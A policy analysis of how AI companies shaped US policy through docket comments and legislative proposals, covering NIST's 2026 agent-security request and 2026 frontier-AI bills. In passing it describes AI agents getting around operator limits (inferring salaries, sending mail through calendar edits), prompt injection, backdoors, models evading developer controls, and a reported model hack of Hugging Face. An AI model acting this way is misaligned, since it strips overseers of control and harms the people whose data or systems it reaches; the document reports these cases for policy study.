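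Companies therefore got much of what they wanted, and some acknowledged it. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations "reflect" its filing, though it still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards. IAPP found that the plan omitted three common requests from organizations: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses. The White House made action against "woke AI" a priority, though few organizations had asked for it.

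The agreement is weak evidence of influence because the companies knew what the White House wanted before they wrote. The January order had made American dominance in AI the goal, and OSTP had promised in its request to remove "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". OpenAI opened its filing by quoting the order, and both OpenAI and Google quoted Vice President Vance's February speech in Paris. Newton observed that the word "safety" had almost disappeared from the large companies' filings.

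Anthropic's 2025 filing adapted to a new audience without giving up the company's main concern, but it asked for less than before. In 2023 Anthropic had asked for compulsory outside testing of advanced models before release. In 2025 it presented testing as a matter of national security and said that developers should have to test for critical risks if there was evidence of them. The government would first need to build the capacity to gather that evidence.

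Chip controls are a better test because the White House could not satisfy both Anthropic and Nvidia. In April 2025, a month after Anthropic filed, the administration restricted H20 sales to China, as Anthropic had asked. In May it announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, which Anthropic had wanted to strengthen. In July, days before the plan came out, Nvidia said the government had promised to license H20 sales to China after all.

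Neither company relied on written comments. Axios (2025) reported that Anthropic's co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark planned to meet administration officials and congressional Republicans in March to argue for stronger controls. Huang met President Trump before the July decision. The docket records Anthropic's arguments in detail, but it can't show why the administration sided with Anthropic in April and Nvidia in July.

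## NIST's 2026 request on the security of AI agents

In January 2026 NIST asked how to secure AI agents, a narrower and more technical question than the White House had asked. An agent chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as email, a web browser or a payment system, so it can do damage that a chatbot's bad answer can't.

CAISI, NIST's center for testing advanced models, published the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) on January 8 and took comments until March 9 (docket NIST-2025-0035). The request covered only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It named three kinds of risk: attackers can feed an agent harmful data, someone can plant a hidden backdoor in a model, and an "uncompromised" model can still threaten security by pursuing the wrong objective. CAISI asked 24 questions and marked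 nine as priorities for people with little time, which made it easier for small companies to reply.

Any resulting guidance would be voluntary, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) said that institutions that engage early may be able to shape the standards before they affect government purchasing and supervisors' decisions.

### What the filers asked for

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026), a paper for the Washington think tank Technology Policy Institute, reviews more than 80 substantive filings. The most common request was for NIST to add material on agents to its existing frameworks instead of writing a separate one. Amazon, Microsoft and several trade associations asked for this. The associations also wanted the guidance to be voluntary and to avoid prescribing designs.

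Building on existing frameworks saves work for companies that already follow them. Staff at a large cloud company know NIST's catalog of security controls, while a start-up may be reading it for the first time. But the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University with no product to protect, also asked NIST to build on existing frameworks. NIST had also pointed respondents to these frameworks in its notice, so the agreement is weak evidence of strategy.

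Companies that sell security products made more revealing requests. The table below draws on Wallsten and Lam, except for TrustMyBot's request, which is from Taylor (2026) in *Docket NIST-2025-0035*.

| Filer | What it sells | What it told NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Okta | Software that manages logins and permissions | Treat agents as "first-class digital identities" |
| GoDaddy | Internet domain names | Use a naming service for agents that is tied to domain names |
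| Cognition | The coding agents Devin and Windsurf | Isolate agents in virtual machines, not containers |
| Splunk | Monitoring software | Standards for logging and monitoring are underdeveloped |
| TrustMyBot | Certification for agents that buy and sell | Agents need a "behavioral trust layer" as well as an identity |
| Google | Models, agents and cloud computing | Develop benchmarks made for agents |

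TrustMyBot's request is the most direct, since the company asked NIST to recognize a need for the service it was building. Cognition's is more technical and depends on the difference between containers and virtual machines. Both separate an agent's work from the rest of a computer, but containers share the core of the host's operating system, so an agent that found a flaw in that core might reach everything else on the machine. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which gives stronger protection but usually takes more memory. The argument is sound, and it also favors companies whose agents already run in virtual machines. A competitor that used containers would have to rebuild part of its product or justify keeping them.

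The companies' beliefs explain these matches about as well as strategy does. People who think identity is the main problem in computer security tend to work for identity companies. Autodesk, which makes design software, also recommended isolating agents and limiting their permissions, though it had no such product to promote.

The largest AI developers also filed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) lists four concerns: harmful actions by agents, leaks of sensitive data, tampering with models, and careless configuration. It calls prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, a "currently unsolved weakness". This admission reflects poorly on the members' own agents. The Forum asked NIST to invest in research,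 tests and guidance, but proposed no duties for its members.

OpenAI also filed on its own. It answered 12 questions, including all nine priority questions, but Wallsten and Lam do not attribute any particular recommendation to OpenAI.

### Anthropic's argument about incidents

Anthropic (2026) argued that NIST's guidance has no category for an agent that does harm when nobody has attacked or misused it. In one example, a company bars an agent from the human-resources system. The agent works out employees' salaries anyway by combining budget documents, offer letters and public information, all of which it has permission to read. In another, an agent without access to email sends a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.

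NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident, which comes from federal law, covers events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority". Anthropic thought neither part of this definition fitted its examples. The agent arguably had authority because the user had granted it access, and in the salary example it read only what it was allowed to read. Anthropic also pointed out that all seven examples of incidents in SP 800-61, NIST's guide to responding to incidents, begin with the words "an attacker".

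Anthropic left out the second half of the definition, under which an event is also an incident if it violates security policies or acceptable use policies. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a later document by NIST, NSA and CISA, quotes the definition in full. If a company's policy forbids staff and software from working out colleagues' salaries, an agent that does so has arguably caused an incident. The gap therefore exists but is narrower than Anthropic suggested, and it is widest where a company has no relevant policy.

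Anthropic also cited NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI as a sign of the gap. The April 2024 draft mentioned "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" and deceptive behavior by AI systems. According to Anthropic, the final version that July dropped both but kept problems on the human side, such as over-reliance and emotional entanglement. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone had asked for the deletion. NIST returned to the subject in its January 2026 request, which mentioned models that "pursue misaligned objectives". But it still described the danger as a threat to confidentiality, availability or integrity, the framing Anthropic objected to.

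A new category of incident would bring Anthropic more scrutiny. The company sells agents, so some of the incidents would be its own, and it could not blame them on a hacker. Wallsten and Lam report that Microsoft, which also sells agents, made the same criticism of the definition. Anthropic limited its exposure by asking only for shared terms, not a duty to report. Describing these cases as failures in which "nothing malfunctioned" might even help it in court, since a customer suing over an agent's action would want to call it a defect. Still, a company worried mainly about lawsuits would have had little reason to raise the subject.

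### Anthropic's products and protocol

Anthropic already offers many of the safeguards in the filing. It recommended that agents show users a plan before acting, ask when unsure what the user wants, and pause before irreversible actions. Its coding product has a mode in which Claude presents a plan before changing any file. The company also reported that Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate in the simplest ones.

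But Anthropic did not ask NIST to require any of this. It warned that prescriptive rules could lock in particular designs before anyone knows which work best. A company that wanted to make its own product the standard would have asked NIST to require its design. Anthropic also benefits from being free to keep changing its products, so the warning serves its own interests too.

The warning is also hard to reconcile with another of Anthropic's arguments. The company said that the damage an agent can do depends less on the model than on the software around it and the environment in which it runs. A model compromised by a prompt injection will do little harm if it has few tools and cannot leave a sealed environment. Anthropic recommended such environments to companies that deploy agents. Yet it advised NIST to set standards for products only if the agency could keep up with the products and had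 a clear theory of what the standards would add. Standards that go beyond the model would constrain Anthropic's products the most, but if Anthropic's argument is right, they may also do the most good.

In its filing, Anthropic is more openly self-interested about protocols. In late 2024 it released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI systems to outside tools and data. A year later it gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic asked NIST to recognize that bodies like this one can produce credible standards much faster than traditional standards organizations. Recognition would help a protocol that Anthropic designed and already uses. Competitors can use MCP too, so Anthropic's advantage is smaller than it would be with a proprietary design. The companies most likely to lose are those that profit from controlling access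 to their own tools. Anthropic gave an unusually candid reason for preferring American stewardship to international processes, "where influence is harder to coordinate".

Anthropic also wanted agents to identify themselves to websites, but objected to intermediaries using this information to block or charge agents by default. It named no company, but Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites and also filed in the docket, could do both. Anthropic sells an agent that browses the web, so it would have to pay such charges or pass them on. Its objection also had a good argument behind it, because developers will hide their agents if identifying them gets them blocked.

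Anthropic is itself a kind of intermediary, because it runs a directory of connectors that it has reviewed. It advises users to try anything from outside the directory in a sandbox first. But it asked NIST to describe a reasonable vetting process for companies that run such marketplaces, and that description would give outsiders a standard for judging Anthropic's own directory.

Anthropic's requests about testing would add more scrutiny. It wanted common tests that would let buyers compare the security of different agents, and it was willing for regulation to include expectations about measurement "where appropriate". A poor result would lose it customers. It also praised CAISI, which had tested several Claude models before release under a voluntary agreement. These requests were softer than its 2023 call for compulsory outside testing, perhaps because NIST has no power to compel tests.

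Anthropic was less forthcoming in its choice of questions. It skipped NIST's whole section on assessing agents' security, including a question about what documentation model developers should give to companies that build agents on their models. OpenAI skipped that question too, according to Wallsten and Lam, while Hugging Face and Databricks answered it. Skipping it is weak evidence of reluctance, because it was not one of NIST's nine priority questions. But Anthropic also skipped five of those nine, so it was not simply following NIST's priorities when it chose what to answer.

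### Could a voluntary standard keep competitors out?

ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned NIST not to assume that everyone has the resources of the largest cloud companies. Guidance built on that assumption could exclude small developers. Wallsten and Lam think the concern deserves attention, since compliance costs fall harder on small firms and a standard based on one design favors companies whose products already match it.

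They doubt that any one company can currently capture the process, because they think no part of an agent system is concentrated enough for one company's preferences to define the framework. The filers sell different parts, including models, identity services, cloud computing, monitoring and sandboxes.

Wallsten and Lam worry more about what happens after NIST chooses a design. Their main example is agent identity, where several companies are promoting their own approaches. If NIST picked one, every other company would have to build for it. The winner would gain a lasting advantage, and the standard could become a barrier to newcomers. Certification schemes or a compulsory layer of enforcement software could have the same effect.

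They argue that making the standard voluntary would change little because other institutions would adopt it. Suppose a start-up sells an agent that books hospital appointments and uses an identity system of its own design. A federal hospital might refuse to buy the agent because its contracts require suppliers to follow the NIST standard. An insurer might charge the start-up more or decline to cover it. If the agent then leaked a patient's records, the patient's lawyer could cite the standard as the measure of reasonable care and argue that the start-up had been negligent. The start-up would have broken no rule, but following the standard from the beginning would probably have been cheaper.

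The evidence is strongest for government purchasing. In 2024 OMB encouraged agencies to put relevant NIST standards into their contracts for generative AI. Wallsten and Lam cite no insurance policy or court case about agents, so those parts of the argument are still predictions, though sensible ones. They don't claim that the standards will harm competition, but they want NIST to examine the question openly while it writes the guidance.

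The filings are less reassuring about capture than Wallsten and Lam suggest. Companies that sell different parts of a system don't have to compete over what NIST recommends. NIST could please Okta, Cognition and Splunk by recommending identity software, stronger isolation and constant monitoring in the same document. A small developer would have to pay for all three out of far less revenue than a large company has. ACT's fear would then have come true even though nobody had captured NIST. Some filers, such as Microsoft and Google, also sell several parts themselves, including models, cloud computing and identity services.

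Wallsten and Lam also say that ACT was the only filer to raise the effect on competition directly. That may be right about the costs for small developers, but Anthropic called open standards "a competition policy tool" and warned about lock-in and gatekeepers. Its concern, though, was competition among AI labs rather than whether a five-person company can afford to comply.

### What NIST has published since

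*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin et al., 2026) is NIST's summary of the comments, published in May 2026. It reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that security worries are holding back their adoption. Commenters also agreed that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to give practical guidance, help companies share information and promote standards.

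NIST's later work on incidents comes closest to a company's filing. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. By then NIST was using the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI", and CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

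NIST, NSA and CISA introduce the term "SI control incident". An agent causes one when it takes significant, uninstructed actions that break the operator's policies or controls, including implicit ones. Actions that an attacker tricks the agent into taking count as instructed, so they fall outside the term. In a footnote, the agencies contrast the term with the older definition of a cybersecurity incident, which Anthropic had criticized. The agent is the source of a control incident, whereas the older definition treats a computer system or information as the target.

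The new term probably covers Anthropic's salary and calendar examples, because the agent got around a limit its operator had set. It fits another of the company's examples less well. In that example, a user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and all emails from a certain person, meaning only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either one. The agent has misunderstood an instruction but hasn't clearly broken a control.

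NIST, NSA and CISA also went further than Anthropic had asked. Their practices include notifying the government of incidents, sharing information publicly and working with independent auditors. The main audience is organizations that train or evaluate very capable agents, so most of the burden would fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors, and little on most of ACT's members.

It is uncertain how much Anthropic and Microsoft contributed to this definition. The agencies present it alongside earlier NIST and statutory text and mention no filing. NIST had raised the problem of uncompromised models before either company filed, and the July 2025 AI Action Plan had already prompted federal work on AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) cites the plan as the reason for a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. There was also a practical worry about securing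 the sandboxes in which developers test models. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the October practices as the most detailed federal guidance so far on the subject.

NIST now plans to update SP 800-61, the incident guide that Anthropic criticized. It can add examples of incidents that involve no attacker, but only Congress can change the statutory definition of an incident. NIST's other recent draft, a classification of attacks on agents and ways to defend against them, does not cover incidents without attackers. NIST (2026) invited comments on that draft on November 9, with a deadline of December 18.

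NIST chose a starting point for agent identity before the January docket closed. In February, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The project would adapt existing standards such as OAuth and OpenID Connect, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. OAuth lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the person is.

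This starting point suited the OpenID Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains OpenID Connect, and vendors such as Okta that already support both standards. But the foundation submitted its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) on March 6, after the concept paper came out, so that filing can't explain NIST's choice. Both standards were widely used, and NIST would have needed a good reason to ignore them.

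The concept paper had its own comment period, and some vendors thought they had a lot at stake. SpruceID, which sells digital credentials, said it responded because NIST's questions "sit at the center of what we build". It complained that the usual way of using OAuth requires a person to approve each interaction. The complaint is reasonable, since an agent that must stop for approval at every step saves its user little time. It is also part of the kind of contest over the default design that Wallsten and Lam expected.

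Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and that they shaped NIST's next planned project. In August, NIST drew on the comments for an article that urged companies to build on existing identity standards. The series continued in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST has also replaced the fixed comment period with continuous feedback, so a small company can now comment whenever it has time.

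NIST's starting point lowers the barrier that Wallsten and Lam describe, because any company can build on OAuth or OpenID Connect without buying a particular vendor's product. A start-up with a different design would still have to support those standards or persuade customers that it doesn't need to. On isolation, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible and strict limits on network access. Their list of technical controls includes no preference between virtual machines and containers, so Cognition has not yet got the one it asked for.

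## Company proposals for US frontier AI law in 2026

In 2026, the largest AI developers published proposals to Congress that no agency had requested. The companies chose when to publish and, with no set questions or page limit, could ask for anything. Their proposals are therefore a good check on what they had told NTIA and the White House in earlier years.

### The proposals and the White House accord

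Three companies published proposals in June. OpenAI (2026) wanted Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models. Anthropic (2026) set out a longer list of duties in its Advanced AI Framework. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), which the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise.

Meta disagreed with all three. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares five companies' policy statements and finds that Meta rejects the premise of reviewing models before release. Mark Zuckerberg argued that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. He proposed instead that companies give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training.

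OpenAI went further in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" before Congress adjourned.

On September 29, President Trump chose a voluntary agreement, signing the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced a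 way to enforce it.

In the table below, Meta's terms come from Pielemeier and colleagues, and those of Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, from press reports.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Who checks the models | Could the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Developers above both a compute threshold and a financial one | Independent evaluators, whom an agency might license and assign | Yes, under several of the options it lists |
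| Anthropic's draft bill | Frontier labs | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Only for an imminent and very large risk |
| OpenAI | A "handful" of well-resourced labs | CAISI and independent assessors | Not proposed |
| Google | Developers of frontier models, at first those above 10^26 FLOP | The developer, with yearly audits by outside firms | No general power to block |
| Meta | Frontier labs that work with the government | Government staff, during training | No |
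| Joint Commitment | The companies that signed | The company and an outside auditor it works with | No |

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had also been showing lawmakers a confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained and reported on October 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. A judge in Washington could then halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*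 (2026).

The figures closely resemble those in SB 53, the California law on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. But the draft bill uses them to decide when the government may act, whereas SB 53 uses them to define the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for and disclose, and gives the state no power to block a model. The draft bill also requires the risk to be imminent, while SB 53 covers any foreseeable and material risk.

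Suppose tests show that a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, but nobody knows of anyone trying to make one. The risk is foreseeable and material, so SB 53 would require the developer to address it. Its lawyers could still argue in court that the risk was not imminent, and the model might stay on sale while they did.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", but the framework listed much broader options. One would let an agency stop a company from deploying further models if it had failed to publish a required report, or if its evaluator had lacked the time or access to evaluate properly. Another would let the agency do so if there were a "significant risk" of catastrophe. Anthropic said that lawmakers might begin with a lighter approach, so the draft doesn't directly contradict the framework,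 but it contains the option that constrains developers least.

The two documents also differ on who pays the evaluators. In June Anthropic suggested government money or a common industry fund so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. Bot Mutiny reports that under the draft the labs could pay evaluators directly, provided the payment did not depend on the results. That condition rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but a lab could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next time, a danger the framework had described as "evaluator shopping".

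In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and a victory for Anthropic's business interests. He argues that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. The draft would create a power to block models, but it would also preempt some state AI laws. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* adds that the draft would effectively leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model.

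Anthropic said it would revise the bill after other safety advocates also objected (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). If Anthropic had drafted the bill purely to look responsible, it would have been foolish to write something its natural allies would attack, though it may equally have expected them never to see this version.

### Duties the companies already met

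When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it acknowledged that the law's requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Its 2026 framework keeps two of those practices, a published safety policy and a system card for each major model. The newer parts are more demanding, because evaluators would see unredacted risk reports and could publish their disagreements with the company, and fines would rise with global revenue.

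Google's plan is the closest to existing practice, because each developer would publish its own safety framework and Google observes that most frontier labs already have one. Until FARO had its own technical standards, auditors would check only whether a company had followed its framework. A company that ran nine of the ten strong tests it promised could therefore fail, while one that promised only three weak tests and ran them all would pass. Auditors would report to FARO in confidence, and companies could correct problems before the report was finished. Google expects audits to cover the substance of safety once people agree on what to measure. That order is reasonable, but the plan sets no date for the second stage. Walker (2026) calls the audits "voluntary" in Google's own summary, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

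OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behavior, which OpenAI itself had already begun to do more widely. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists compulsory alignment tests before deployment among the company's requests. Lehane, however, describes such a test as something OpenAI introduced for its own Astra model. The two are easy to confuse because the company describes its own safeguards and the rules it wants in very similar terms.

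The Joint Commitment required little that was new from most of its signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI already worked with outside testers. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta had promised in August that an independent board would approve its safety criteria for releasing models. That promise covers much of the fourth layer. The third layer probably required more of Meta, because Pielemeier and colleagues found no reference to external audits in the company's policy statement.

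### Thresholds and open weights

Anthropic's framework would cover a developer only if it trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP and had either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. Google's initial test has a higher compute threshold but no financial one, so a developer that exceeded Google's compute threshold but neither of Anthropic's financial thresholds would meet Google's initial test and fall outside Anthropic's framework.

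| Hypothetical developer | Anthropic's framework | Google's initial test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP, $2 billion in AI revenue | Covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $100 million in AI revenue, $600 million in research spending | Not covered | Covered |

Anthropic's proposal is harder to explain as an attempt to keep start-ups out, because it exempts start-ups until they become large, even if they develop frontier models. Fixed costs such as audits would still burden the smaller companies above that size threshold more than the larger ones.

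OpenAI also wanted to exempt start-ups and researchers far from the frontier. Lehane added that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", which is consistent with OpenAI's 2024 comment to NTIA. But some of the proposed duties would be difficult for a company that publishes its weights to meet. Anthropic's framework would let an agency, in extreme cases, require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use. Meta could not do that for a model that people had downloaded, so the risk of such an order might discourage it from publishing weights at all. The issue affected Meta's own products, since Axios reports that it announced new open-weight models at the same time as its board.

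### Who would write the standards

Under Google's plan, industry representatives would sit on FARO's board beside independent directors. Google models FARO partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for American brokers under Securities and Exchange Commission supervision. FARO could pay enough to attract AI experts, which a government agency often can't. But it would also give the largest developers a formal role in setting the requirements newcomers would have to meet when they join. Google responds that such bodies work under the "ultimate veto" of a government agency. That veto helps only if the agency's staff know enough to recognize a bad standard, and one of Google's main reasons for wanting FARO is that government has too few people with that expertise.

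Google would leave everyday uses of AI, such as chatbots, to existing law with some amendments. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* argues that this division influences which harms lawmakers think need special attention. The division also defines a category of AI in a way that has a commercial effect, as did Google's 2023 request that NTIA distinguish generative AI from the kinds of AI in its older products.

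OpenAI would give the central role to CAISI, but didn't intend to wait for it. The company planned to develop standards with other labs "with or without government support", and was writing its own system for reporting misalignment incidents. Lehane hoped this would "help inform broader federal policy". If a company's practice becomes the industry's standard and Congress then copies that standard into law, the company will have met the requirement years before its competitors. The Joint Commitment could become law in the same way, since it includes the suggestion that "it may make sense to codify these steps", quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

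Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI must evaluate a model before release but can't block the release, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). A staff shortage at CAISI would therefore not delay releases. Anthropic's framework is stricter on this point, because it would let an agency act against a developer whose evaluation was missing or inadequate.

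### The charge of regulatory capture

The best-known accusation came a year before these proposals, in October 2025, when David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for state laws he thought were hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53 spared smaller companies. The second point is stronger because anyone can check it against the law's text.

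In 2026, competitors raised a related complaint about who gets to define the rules for AI. Pielemeier and colleagues cite a post on this by Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses. Exempting companies below the threshold doesn't fully address the complaint, because those companies may hope to outgrow the exemption, and their customers may ask them to follow the frontier labs' standards anyway. But Cohere also competes with the companies it criticized, so it has its own reason to want fewer rules.

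Lehane reversed the accusation, arguing that frontier labs already set their own rules and that public standards would reduce their power. This fairly describes the position in 2026, but it supports rules written by a public body better than rules that begin as an agreement among the labs.

Some of the requests would burden the companies that made them. Anthropic's framework would create a legal power to halt the company's own releases, and would let developers be sued under state law even if they obeyed federal law. The second concession could be expensive, as Duball reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI asked for a duty to notify any organization whose security its models had breached without permission, and it was facing a lawsuit over its models' hack of Hugging Face when the Joint Commitment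 was signed. A company might support such a duty because it expects lawmakers to impose one anyway, but OpenAI would still have to comply.

### What changed since the companies' comments

OpenAI changed its position more than Anthropic did. In March 2025 it offered the White House voluntary cooperation in return for preemption of state laws. That week, Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) described how leading AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and competition with China. Eighteen months later, Lehane wanted compulsory federal rules and endorsed four California bills. OpenAI still wanted preemption, but only once a comprehensive federal framework was in place.

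Lehane admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills, and attributed the change to the recent jump in AI's capabilities. He pointed to research in which AI agents completed tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. A sincere change of mind should have earlier evidence of this kind behind it. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) gives a more tactical explanation, that OpenAI lobbied state legislatures for safety laws "the industry can live with" because the industry's effort to get a friendly federal law was failing. Companies that can't avoid state laws benefit from having similar ones everywhere. Yet OpenAI also backed compulsory outside audits in Illinois, which went beyond the laws in California and New York. This pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode.

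Anthropic's main request has been steadier. In 2023 it asked NTIA for compulsory outside testing before a model's release. In 2025 it made such duties depend on further evidence, and in 2026 it returned to compulsory evaluation. But the 2026 framework requires developers to engage an evaluator "regularly", so a company could release a model between reviews. Anthropic also lowered its compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. Crossing the threshold would now trigger a full set of duties instead of only registration.

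On preemption, Anthropic moved toward its competitors. It didn't ask for preemption in 2025. In June 2026 it said Congress should not override state laws unless the federal regime was at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. The draft bill would override some state laws in return for a federal regime that omits several of those measures. Amodei had written that Anthropic's peers were coming around to its positions, which was true of compulsory testing but only partly true of preemption.

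### Influence outside the public record

The public learned the draft bill's contents only through a leak, although Anthropic says it had been advocating the underlying proposals to lawmakers since June. Docket comments can't reveal this kind of contact, so researchers have looked for other ways to study it.

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences government. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or steering which topics policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of the information that reaches policymakers. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favored some goals over others. Their concern is closer to the objections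 to Anthropic's draft bill than to Sacks's fear that heavy rules would keep out start-ups.

The interviews help identify channels of influence but can't measure them. Seventeen people are a small sample, and an expert may mention agenda-setting because it is widely discussed. Agenda-setting is also hard to detect in a docket, because an agency publishes its questions after someone has decided what to ask.

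*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies can use safety technology itself to influence the law. Evaluations and alignment techniques may direct regulators toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. Google's plan is a good example, since auditors would start by checking the labs' existing frameworks. An evaluation that helps a company avoid stricter rules may still be a good test. The paper analyzes how particular technologies relate to legal rules, so it can show that a technique could influence the law in this way, but not how often companies intend it to or whether regulators go along.

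## What evidence companies cite in their comments

Several experts whom Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed mentioned companies' control of the information that reaches policymakers. A company can withhold information, or it can supply so much that it gains control over a regulator's decisions, which is called information capture. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) explains how this happens.

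### How too much information can capture a regulator

American courts generally let a party challenge a rule only on points that it raised during the comment period, and they give little weight to points without detail and documentation. A company that may want to sue therefore has good reason to raise every objection it can think of, with evidence for each. Appeals courts limit the length of briefs, but administrative law doesn't limit how much a company may send to an agency, and the agency has to consider all of it.

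Groups with less money then struggle to keep up, because tracking the rule costs them more and the disputes become so technical that they can't easily explain to donors why the work matters. Some give up, and agency staff hear mostly from one well-informed side that can also threaten to sue. Wagner thinks this can happen even when officials are determined to resist the industry, and even when the industry isn't trying to manipulate anyone.

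If this were happening in AI policy, we would expect companies' comments to contain more technical evidence than other commenters', and poorer groups to submit few comments. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) found few comments from such groups on 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution, where industry submitted about 81% of the comments and public interest groups submitted 4%.

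Companies have less reason to behave this way in AI dockets. Most of these dockets were requests for information, which usually produce no rule to challenge in court. OSTP also set a page limit for filings on the AI Action Plan, the kind of filter that Wagner says administrative law lacks.

### The test on AI dockets

Tran and colleagues counted the sources cited in the 2,664 comments they kept from 40 federal AI dockets. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find each sentence with a hyperlink, footnote or reference and match it to its source. To check the model, they labeled 4,813 items by hand in 101 comments. The model found about 90% of the citing sentences they had labeled, and about 82% of the sentences it returned were correct. For links and footnotes, both figures were about 80%.

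The researchers sorted 26,540 citations into research articles, government documents, legal sources and websites. They then estimated how many citations each kind of commenter would include in a comment of the same length. A typical business comment had about four citations, while a university comment of that length had nearly ten. The table shows each group's rate as a multiple of the business rate. "Unclear" means chance could explain the difference.

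| Commenter | All citations | Research | Government documents | Law | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 | 8.16 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 | 2.55 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | Unclear | 2.29 | 3.33 | 1.73 |
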